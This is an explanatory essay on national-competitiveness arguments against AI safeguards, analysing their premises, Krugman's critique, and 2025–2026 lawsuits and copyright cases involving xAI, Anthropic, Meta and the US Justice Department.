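# National competitiveness arguments against AI safeguards in courts, agencies and legislatures

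## What the competitiveness argument says and what "competitiveness" means

Legislatures have begun to require the people who build and use artificial intelligence to test systems before release, disclose how they work, report accidents and take reasonable care against harm. These legal duties are called safeguards here. Opponents of a safeguard often make the competitiveness argument, which is that the safeguard would harm their country's position relative to rival countries, today above all China, and should therefore be blocked, weakened or delayed. In April 2026, for instance, the US Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. One of the department's senior officials said that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation and that laws like Colorado's threaten national and economic security. Colorado repealed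 and replaced the law on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

Companies and legislators argue the same way, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gathers many examples. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said America would beat China by innovating, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned a White House office that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri finds a narrower version of the argument in Beijing, where officials trim procedural rules to move faster but keep strict control over content.

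### Five premises

The argument sounds like one claim, but it needs five things to be true at once:

1. The cost premise: the safeguard slows or burdens domestic developers enough to matter.
2. The asymmetry premise: foreign rivals do not bear an equal burden.
3. The durability premise: a lead, once held or lost, lasts long enough to be worth protecting.
4. The stakes premise: losing the lead would do more harm than the safeguard prevents.
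5. The authority premise: the court or agency that hears the argument may lawfully weigh national competitiveness.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation makes strategic sense only if three premises are all true, and these correspond roughly to cost, durability and stakes. Asymmetry should be a separate premise because a burden at home does not by itself change a lead. Suppose a domestic developer is eight months ahead and a new rule delays it by two months. If the rival's government imposes a rule that also causes a two-month delay, the lead is still eight months. In general, a lead of *L* months becomes *L* − (*d* − *r*), where *d* is the delay at home and *r* the delay abroad. A company can document *d* from its own compliance budget, but to estimate *d* − *r* it also has to know how much rules abroad delay its rivals, which is much harder.

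The conclusion follows only if every premise holds. A rule that requires only an afternoon of paperwork won't lose anyone a lead. If the lead would have disappeared within months anyway, little is lost by adopting the rule. If the rule prevents more harm than the lead is worth, the country should accept the delay. And a judge who is not allowed to consider national competitiveness must set the argument aside even if all its claims are true.

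The competitiveness argument fails in these cases, but it is only one possible argument against a rule. The Justice Department's legal claim against Colorado was that the state's law violated the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from discriminating unjustifiably between people. The strength of that claim does not depend on whether China has an AI industry.

Two of the premises trade off against each other, because a short lead can be worth a lot if the country can do something decisive with it. Abiri rejects the argument overall but concedes that the bargain might be rational if a single year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve breakthroughs in defence. So "long enough" in the durability premise has no fixed length, and anyone who defends the argument by citing a six-month lead needs to explain what would happen in those six months.

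Confidence in the whole argument can be no higher than confidence in its weakest premise, and will normally be lower. Somebody who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33 percent (0.8^5). The premises are probably not independent, since a lead that lasts is also more likely to matter, so the right figure may be higher, though still well short of the certainty with which people usually make the argument.

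### What a country might lead in

Each premise mentions a lead or a position, and speakers seldom say in what. Google told the White House that there is a "global AI competition" whose outcome policy decisions will determine, as Abiri notes, but an outcome could be any of these:

- One firm's edge over another, which may be a domestic rival as easily as a foreign one.
- National productivity, meaning output per hour of work across the whole economy. Living standards depend mostly on this.
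- Market share: the portion of world sales of chips, models or cloud computing that goes to domestic companies.
- A lead in model capability, which people measure by test scores or by how many months the second-best country needs to catch up.
- Military advantage. This depends on what armed forces and intelligence services actually put to use, so a country can have the best models and still lack it.
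- Power to set standards. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had this in mind in a 2023 speech that Abiri quotes, which warned that China's ruling party might pull in front and write the rules for AI itself.

The same rule can raise competitiveness in one of these senses and lower it in another. Take an invented country, Norland, whose only large AI company sells a model that reads X-rays. Parliament requires an independent laboratory to test any such model before a hospital may use it, and the test takes five months. During those months a foreign company signs up hospitals around the world, and the Norland company's share of world sales drops from 40 to 30 percent. Norland's own hospitals had mostly refused to buy from anyone because they could not tell a good model from a bad one. Once they have the test results, they start buying, and their radiologists get through more scans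 an hour. Two neighbouring countries that have no laboratory adopt Norland's test as their own entry requirement. The company's chief executive can truthfully tell parliament that the rule hurt Norland's competitiveness (market share), and the health minister can truthfully reply that it helped (productivity, and power over standards). The country's model capability is unchanged, since the test governs sales to hospitals and does not restrict research.

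Foreign policy specialists have noticed the same vagueness. Interviewing Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, for the Carnegie Endowment, Chris Chivvis called "competition" an odd word for relations between states, which scholars more often describe in terms of conflict or war. He asked Kahl what it means to say that America is competing with China. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary said the United States was doing well if the measure was building the biggest and best model, but doubted that the contest was only about chatbots. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) goes further, arguing that there is no single finish line because the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership.

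### Krugman's objection

The economist Paul Krugman attacked the whole idea of national competitiveness decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Competitiveness*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Krugman (1994) rejected President Clinton's comparison of each nation to a big corporation in the global marketplace. He argued that a corporation goes out of business if it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders, but a country does not, and it has no bottom line to show whether it is failing. The trade balance cannot serve as one. Mexico ran huge surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners refused to lend to it, and large deficits after 1990 because they had regained confidence.

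Countries also compete differently from firms. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so Pepsi's success tends to come at Coca-Cola's expense. The big industrial countries, by contrast, are one another's main customers and suppliers. If Europe prospers, it buys more from America and sells America better goods for less.

Krugman granted that international competition could in principle lower a country's living standards. The country might have to keep cutting its export prices to sell abroad, so that its people could afford less even as they produced more each year. He checked whether this had happened to the United States by comparing two official series. Real GNP per hour measures what Americans produce. "Command GNP" per hour measures what that output can buy, because it values exports by the imports they pay for. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, command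 GNP per hour should lag well behind real GNP per hour.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, yearly | Growth in purchasing power per hour, yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

Growth in purchasing power slowed sharply after 1973, but 91 percent of the slowdown came from slower productivity growth at home. Results for Europe and Japan were similar. The problem people called a loss of competitiveness was almost entirely domestic.

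These figures are old, and the world trades more than it did. But Krugman returned to the question in May 2026 in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, which focuses on information technology, an industry the United States dominates. On the usual measure, which holds prices constant, American productivity has pulled far ahead of Europe's. Krugman instead values output at each year's prices and adjusts for differences in price levels between countries. On that basis, a European worker produced about 86 percent as much per hour as an American in 2000 and about 87 percent in 2024.

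Most of the gains from making technology go to the people who buy it. Output per hour in American computer manufacturing has grown more than fourteenfold since 1988, while in hospitals it has hardly changed. This made computers much cheaper but did not make computer workers fourteen times richer than nurses. Krugman gives a stylised example. Suppose productivity grows 10 percent a year in IT and not at all in everything else, and IT is a tenth of the American economy and none of Europe's. Measured American growth is then 0.1 × 10 percent, or 1 percent a year, and European growth is zero. Yet the relative value of what an hour of work produces in the two economies never changes, because the price of IT falls as fast as its output rises and Europeans buy at the lower price too.

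If this is right, a country that lost its lead in building AI models could still be about as rich as before, provided it was good at using them. *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the objection of Krugman's critics, including Noah Smith and Luis Garicano, who think the divergence is real because technology companies kept much of the gain as profits and share value. How much of the gain from AI will pass to users depends on how hard AI companies have to compete on price.

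### The reply: security, and races with one winner

Some replies to Krugman do little to answer his argument. In 2011 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that nations do compete in innovation, citing its own finding that the United States ranked last of 40 countries and regions in improvement over the previous decade. But a ranking of improvement is weak evidence of who is ahead, and it doesn't show whether anyone's living standards suffered. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* objects instead that policy-makers never understood the word quite as Krugman assumed. That may well be true, but they still need to say what they did mean.

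The best reply is that prosperity and power work differently. Americans get cheaper goods if China's factories become twice as productive, but they gain nothing if China doubles its ability to break into American computer networks. Military strength is relative, so countries compete for it roughly as Coke and Pepsi compete for customers. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, had already argued that failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Krugman's 1994 argument is compatible with this point, since he accepted that countries are always rivals for status and power. He objected to people drawing conclusions about wages from that rivalry.

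In 2026 Krugman made the exception himself, writing that Europe should worry about the risk that another power will cut it off from strategically important technology. This happened three weeks later. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them for every foreign national, and Anthropic said it would have to disable both for all its customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order was an export control, a rule that limits the sale of a technology to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department lifted it on June 30. Dubach concludes that Krugman's argument concerns the average outcome, while the security argument concerns the worst one.

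The episode is good evidence that depending on another country's AI is risky. It is weaker evidence for the competitiveness argument as Americans use it, because the United States is the supplier here. A safeguard would expose Americans to the same risk only if it set their developers back so far that they had to rely on foreign ones.

AI would be a further exception if it were a winner-take-most technology, one in which a small early advantage grows until the leader has nearly everything. Krugman describes a mild form of this, in which IT firms settle in Silicon Valley because other IT firms are already there. The strong form concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent strategic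 advantage, and he thinks key parts of this story need closer examination. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names the belief as one motive for the Biden administration's limits on China's access to advanced chips. If the belief is correct, second place is worth very little, Krugman's reassurance fails, and the competitiveness argument depends almost entirely on the durability premise.

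Both exceptions also narrow the argument. Colorado's law dealt with software for mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Anyone who objects to such a law on grounds of national power has to show how mortgage software contributes to military strength. There may be a connection, since the same general-purpose models serve both and commercial revenue pays for research, but evidence is needed to show how much a rule on lending would weaken it.

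### Who decides, and what they must justify

Whether anyone asks for that evidence depends a good deal on where the argument appears. In a lawsuit, each side submits a written argument, called a brief. The judge has to justify the decision using the law and the facts in the record, and can expect a higher court to check that reasoning. The authority premise matters most here, because judges may strike down a statute only if someone shows that it conflicts with a higher law, such as the Constitution, and not because it is bad for the country.

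An agency comment is a written submission to a government body that is considering a rule or gathering views. Anyone may send one, and the agency's officials make the decision. When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, answer the significant comments and explain its choice. A court can throw the rule out if the explanation is unreasonable or relies on factors Congress did not want the agency to consider, so whether the authority premise holds depends on the statute. An agency that only asks for information, as the White House science office did in early 2025 for its AI plan, does not have to respond to the comments it receives.

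Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators and officials directly, such as through meetings, draft wording or testimony. The legislators decide, and they answer mainly to voters. They may give national competitiveness as much weight as they like, even without evidence, as long as the law they pass is constitutional. The authority premise is therefore nearly always true here, and legislators choose how closely to examine the other four.

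Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid act of Congress can preempt state law on the same subject. AI companies have asked for this, arguing that they would otherwise have to comply with a "patchwork" of differing state laws all at once. OpenAI told the White House that the patchwork could undermine American leadership, and Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Proskauer, a law firm, describes President Trump's Executive Order 14365 as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws.

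In its case against Colorado, the AI company xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law or an act while the lawsuit continues. The standard is demanding because the judge has not yet heard the full case. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that the party asking must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. National competitiveness fits most naturally under the public interest, where a judge has some discretion, but the party must still show that it will probably win on the law.

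An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party to the case but wants to inform the court, often a trade association, a group of scholars or a government. In Colorado, the Justice Department instead asked to intervene, which would make it a party. Amicus briefs suit the competitiveness argument because the filer can describe consequences for a whole industry or country without having to prove a claim of its own. But nobody cross-examines the filer, so a figure for the cost of a rule can reach the judge untested. This weakness matters for the cost and asymmetry premises.

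## Lawsuits against state AI laws

In January 2026 the US Attorney General created a team of government lawyers whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's founding memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), opens with the competitiveness argument, quoting Executive Order 14365: US policy is to sustain the country's "global AI dominance" with as little regulation as possible. The memo then gives the legal grounds for lawsuits. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Competitiveness is the department's policy reason for suing, but a judge could not rule in its favor on that ground.

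Companies that sue states have the same difficulty. Four legal doctrines leave some room for national competitiveness arguments, but each also requires the challenger to prove something else.

### The public interest

The Supreme Court relied partly on the public interest in *Winter*, the 2008 case behind the four-part test for preliminary injunctions. Environmental groups had won an injunction limiting the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales, during training off southern California. The Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had appealed, holding that the public's interest in crews who can find enemy submarines outweighed the harm to the animals. Senior officers had given sworn statements about how the restrictions would disrupt particular exercises.

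An AI company suing to block a state law is in a weaker position than the Navy was. The Navy was opposing an injunction, and a strong public interest can be enough to defeat one. The company is seeking an injunction, so it must also meet the other three requirements.

A competitiveness argument may add nothing to a constitutional challenge, even a strong one. Courts often hold that the public has no interest in enforcing an unconstitutional law, so a challenger who will probably win has usually already met the public-interest test. xAI relied on this rule when it asked a court to block a California law.

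A challenger whose claim is neither strong nor weak may still get an injunction, at least in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a judge there may grant one if the challenger raises "serious questions" about the law's validity, the balance of hardships tips sharply the challenger's way, and the other two requirements are met. Evidence that a state was about to damage the whole American industry could matter in such a case. But this kind of injunction lasts only until the court decides the case, so the company would need to support the durability premise over a short period, by showing how much ground the country would lose in a year or two and why it could not recover it later.

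### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state instead of at its plant just across the border in California. To comply, the grower would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000. The Court struck down the order and held that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefit.

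The *Pike* test, which seems suited to complaints about a patchwork of state laws, counts only burdens on trade between states. A Colorado rule that made Californian developers less competitive with Chinese ones would matter only to the extent that it also obstructed commerce between Colorado and the rest of the country. A company challenging the rule has to prove the cost of compliance, show that this cost hampers the interstate market and doesn't just lower some sellers' profits, and show that the benefits to Colorado are far too small to justify the burden.

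*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. The state imports nearly all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere, and the producers alleged that compliance would raise their production costs by about 9 percent. They argued that a state may almost never adopt a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that rule. The producers also lost under *Pike*, five to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Of the five, three thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, and four thought the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

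*Pike* balancing survived, since six justices were still willing to apply it in cases of this kind. But the pork producers had a cost figure for their own industry and lost, so a challenge based on a forecast about China is unlikely to succeed. AI companies' best reply is that a developer trains a general-purpose model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule about training may in practice bind the whole country. This is a serious argument against a rule on how to build a model, but a much weaker one against a rule that a bank must notify loan applicants in Denver, since the bank can follow that rule in Colorado and ignore it in Utah.

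### Foreign affairs

The Supreme Court has sometimes set aside state laws because they interfered with foreign policy, and these cases are the closest in subject to the China argument. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had passed more flexible sanctions that the President could adjust, and the Court held that the state law interfered with this federal policy.

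*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the AI cases because it involved compelled disclosure. California required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. The President had made agreements with Germany and other governments to settle Holocaust-era insurance claims through a voluntary process. The Court held, five to four, that California's law conflicted with the President's policy.

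In both cases the challengers could show how the state law undercut a specific federal decision about a foreign country. An executive order in favour of AI dominance is much less specific and mainly concerns domestic regulation. The Court has also limited what a President can do alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though the President wanted to carry out a judgement of the International Court of Justice.

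If the President agreed with China on a joint system for testing AI models and a state then imposed tests that conflicted with the agreement, a developer would have a good argument under *Garamendi* that the state's tests were preempted. The developer would not need to show that America is losing a race. xAI did not rely on foreign-affairs preemption against either Colorado or California.

### Free speech

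Many AI safeguards require companies to publish something, and the First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. How hard a court looks at such a law depends on the kind of speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Most laws fail.
- Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, from *Central Hudson* (1980), the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
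- Under *Zauderer* (1985), the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service if they are reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

All three tests concern the state's purpose and how well the law fits it. A company can make its costs relevant by arguing that a disclosure is unduly burdensome or broader than necessary, but it then has to prove what the disclosure costs. The country's competitive position against China is even less directly relevant to the tests.

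Fear of China has helped the federal government defend a restriction in court. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The justices accepted that Congress had good reason to stop Beijing from collecting data on the app's American users.

### xAI against Colorado

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, was to take effect on June 30, 2026. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose the risks to customers, the public and the state. Each violation could cost $20,000.

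xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four main claims. The company argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing Grok to express the state's views on race and diversity. It argued that the law regulates conduct entirely outside Colorado and fails the *Pike* test, since the duties apply wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident and xAI has no offices there. It also called key terms unconstitutionally vague and alleged a violation of the Equal Protection Clause, because the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

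In the complaint's introduction, xAI raised national competitiveness only once, near the end, warning that Colorado would put its own political preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance." None of the complaint's four claims depends on that sentence.

xAI made better use of what Colorado's own leaders had said. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the bill, partly about a patchwork of state rules. Weiser, now the defendant, had called it "really problematic" in August 2025. The two of them and other officials had asked the legislature for a delay so that the law would not drive business out of the state. These are useful admissions about the cost premise. They say little about asymmetry with China, because a business that leaves Colorado for Texas is still American.

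The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. Its complaint opened with the AI race, but its only claim was that the law violated equal protection. The department objected that the law excused discrimination designed to advance diversity while requiring companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group such as women or Black applicants. To win, the department would have had to prove that Colorado was treating people differently by race or sex without sufficient justification. Colorado could have answered that federal employment law has restricted disparate impact since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

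The dispute never got that far because xAI and the attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and on May 14 Colorado replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of care. It mainly requires companies to tell people when they use automated systems for important decisions and to explain unfavorable decisions to them.

Colorado replaced SB 24-205 before any court had ruled on the merits, so no court decided whether the law was constitutional, and neither side can cite the case as a precedent. xAI's original claims challenge a law that has been repealed, and federal courts normally dismiss such claims as moot. To challenge the new law, xAI would have to show how the new duties injure it.

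The lawsuit may have led the legislature to act sooner, but it is hard to know how much sooner because Colorado's leaders had been asking for changes since 2024. Even after the repeal, a federal proposal singled out the old law in July, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

### xAI against California

A court has ruled in the California case, which concerns Assembly Bill 2013. The law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. The law exempts systems built for national security and available only to federal agencies, which removes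 the most direct military objection.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a short disclosure of its own the next day. It then asked for an injunction in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The company argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

xAI's trade-secret argument is that models differ largely because their training data differ, so a company that finds good data its rivals lack will have a better model for as long as it keeps the source secret. If it has to publish its sources, or even the size of its datasets, rivals can see what they are missing and get it. xAI said this would take away its "competitive edge", and the introduction ends by warning that the law "threatens to gut the AI industry."

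A disclosure that helps OpenAI or Google catch up with xAI would erode xAI's edge but might not hurt the United States, and American models might even improve on average. A better argument for xAI's industry-wide claim was that companies will spend less on finding good data if they can't keep what they find to themselves. This is the usual economic case for protecting trade secrets, and it could apply here, but xAI cited no evidence for its sentence about gutting the industry. Neither the introduction nor the two pages on hardship and the public interest mentions China or any other foreign rival, though a Chinese developer can read a California disclosure as easily as an American one can.

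Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, since it had disclosed as little as it could and the state had not promised to leave it alone. On the merits, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) recounts, he found all three claims insufficient at this stage:

- **Trade secrets.** Datasets could qualify in principle, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Its complaint even conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap.
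- **Speech.** The judge thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech and applied the intermediate test. He did not believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from them, but he left open whether the law demands more than it needs to.
- **Vagueness.** xAI said the law failed to define "dataset", a word it had used throughout its own complaint without apparent trouble.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. This is a bad sign for the competitiveness argument in court. xAI knows its own datasets better than anyone, yet it failed to show in enough detail that disclosure would weaken its competitive position. A claim about national competitiveness needs such evidence from many companies, as well as evidence about foreign ones. Although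 a company can't describe a secret in a public filing without revealing it, courts can accept evidence about secrets under seal, and xAI itself cited protective orders that judges had issued for AI training data.

The judge found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but not the likelihood of success he required, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

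xAI's competitors provide some evidence on cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their disclosures, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. OpenAI's describes its data only in broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and data from users. If summaries that general are enough, the law costs very little. xAI's concern is that the state could reject them and demand more.

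xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that even a partial list of sources could tip off rivals, and California replied that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The state bases its case on "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed an amicus brief for California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to an ingredient label and urged the judges to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University usually defends free speech against governments, but it sides with the state in wanting relaxed review for accurate information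 about products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

The appeals court heard argument on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is probably the hardest question for the state, because the twelve topics are a minimum. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision as of November 28. The district court has paused its proceedings, and the duty to disclose remains in force.

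The judges might allow the AI law to cover some topics and block it on others, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's climate disclosure requirements in November. That court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

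xAI has made the same argument to the Supreme Court. In an amicus brief in a drug-industry case about compelled disclosure, xAI (2026) said that protecting its datasets is critical to its own "competitive position in the AI space."

### The Justice Department in Minnesota

In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's views without joining the case, in xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota, another of the company's cases. The state had made companies liable if users can "nudify" images of people with their AI tools, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI argued that the law violates the First Amendment and objected that it holds a company liable whether or not the company knew or intended what a user did. The department took no side on whether the court should grant an injunction, but it argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and warned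 that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Judge Donovan Frank heard the case on August 19 and said he would rule soon.

Apps that undress people in photographs contribute nothing to national power, so the warning about competitiveness must concern the law's effect on general image models. The strongest argument is that no developer can fully prevent misuse of such a model, so liability without fault might lead companies to withdraw useful tools. This is an objection to how Minnesota wrote its law. The state could meet it by requiring only reasonable precautions, and the effect on America's position would be tiny either way.

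The department formed another AI task force in November, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

One lawsuit in 2026 reversed the usual competitiveness argument. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. These limits were contract terms rather than legal duties, so they are not safeguards in the strict sense, but like safeguards they were meant to prevent harm. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

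More than thirty OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief in support, in a personal capacity. They argued that punishing a leading US AI company would damage the country's industrial and scientific competitiveness. xAI and the Justice Department had invoked the same national interest against the states, but the employees used it to defend a developer's right to restrict its own product. Both arguments were predictions and would need the same kind of evidence.

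Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, mainly because she found that officials had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic could win on that ground without showing harm to the country's AI industry. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. As in *Winter*, national security counted most when the government was resisting a court order.

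## Copyright, antitrust and unfair-competition suits against AI developers

Courts can also restrain AI developers under general laws that predate generative AI. Authors have sued developers for copying their books, the federal government has sued Google for monopolizing search, and nonprofits have asked a California judge to halt frontier development. The developers or their allies have often warned that a loss would harm the country. This argument has a stronger legal basis here than in a challenge to a state statute, because copyright law lets judges consider benefits to the public, and judges have some discretion over what a losing defendant must do.

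### Public benefit in the fair-use test

US copyright law normally forbids copying a protected work without permission. The main defense is fair use, and the statute lists four factors for judging it: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Courts consider public benefit mainly under the first and fourth fair-use factors. Under the first, a judge asks whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original. Under the fourth, the judge may compare the public's gain with the owner's loss, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code so programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. In ruling for Google, the Court considered how large the public benefits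 were and whether they related to copyright's purpose, the creation of new expression.

A developer claiming fair use can argue that its models help people write, program and do research. A judge could also consider a lead over China, since the four fair-use factors are not exhaustive, but that benefit has little to do with new expression, and the defendant has the burden of proving fair use. Politicians face no such limits, and in 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House to protect training as fair use.

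### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, issued in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria addressed the warning that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He described it as more rhetorical than legal and called it "ridiculous". He reasoned that the companies expected to earn billions or trillions of dollars from these products, so they would find a way to pay for copyrighted works if they really needed them. He added that a defendant who loses on fair use often just has to buy a license, and must stop only if it can't or won't pay.

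Meta's own documents supported him. The company forecast $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. Its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, about 0.02 percent of the lower forecast.

The comparison makes licensing look easier than it was. Meta had talked only to several major publishers, and it found that individual authors usually held the rights it needed and that no organization could license them collectively, so a company willing to pay may not be able to find every rights holder. Chhabria was also answering an extreme claim. The competitiveness argument depends only on the smaller harm of American developers falling behind foreign ones who pay less. A forecast of Meta's revenue can't show whether that would happen, because it doesn't include foreign developers' costs.

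Meta won the case anyway. Chhabria thought that training would often be illegal because models can flood the market with competing works, but the thirteen authors who sued had offered no evidence that Llama would do this to their books. He stressed that the ruling covered only them. Because Meta won, the case doesn't show how a loss would have affected the company.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic had to pay. Two days before Chhabria's ruling for Meta, Judge William Alsup of the same court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case*. In July he certified a class action over the pirated books, which let three authors sue on behalf of a large group of copyright owners. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit for an immediate appeal, saying it faced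 "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025).

Five trade groups, including TechNet (2025), supported the company in an amicus brief. They pointed out that a court can award up to $150,000 per work without proof of harm. With as many as seven million claimants, the total could reach $1.05 trillion, more than Switzerland's annual output. They argued that almost any company facing such a sum would settle, so no appeals court would rule on the legal questions. They also argued that other authors would bring similar suits, investors would avoid AI companies, and "America's technological competitiveness" would suffer.

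The trade groups had the least evidence for the last of these steps. They reported that venture capitalists had put $53.6 billion into American generative AI companies between 2019 and 2024, against $6.8 billion in Europe. These figures show that the United States was far ahead, but not how much of the money would leave or whether copyright suits threatened foreign developers any less. The earlier steps had support from outside the industry. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for writers who want their work widely read, also asked for review, along with digital-rights and library groups, and also noted the financial pressure to settle.

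Anthropic settled before the Ninth Circuit ruled. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work (Levy, *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*). That implies about 500,000 works, roughly a fourteenth of the trade groups' figure of seven million, because many of the files were duplicates or had no timely copyright registration. The price per work was a fiftieth of the legal maximum, so the whole settlement was about one seven-hundredth of the sum in the trade groups' warning. The court approved it in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*).

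Investors continued to fund the company. On September 2, 2025, a week after the parties disclosed their deal, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. In February 2026 it raised another $30 billion at $380 billion, and by November it had filed to sell shares to the public.

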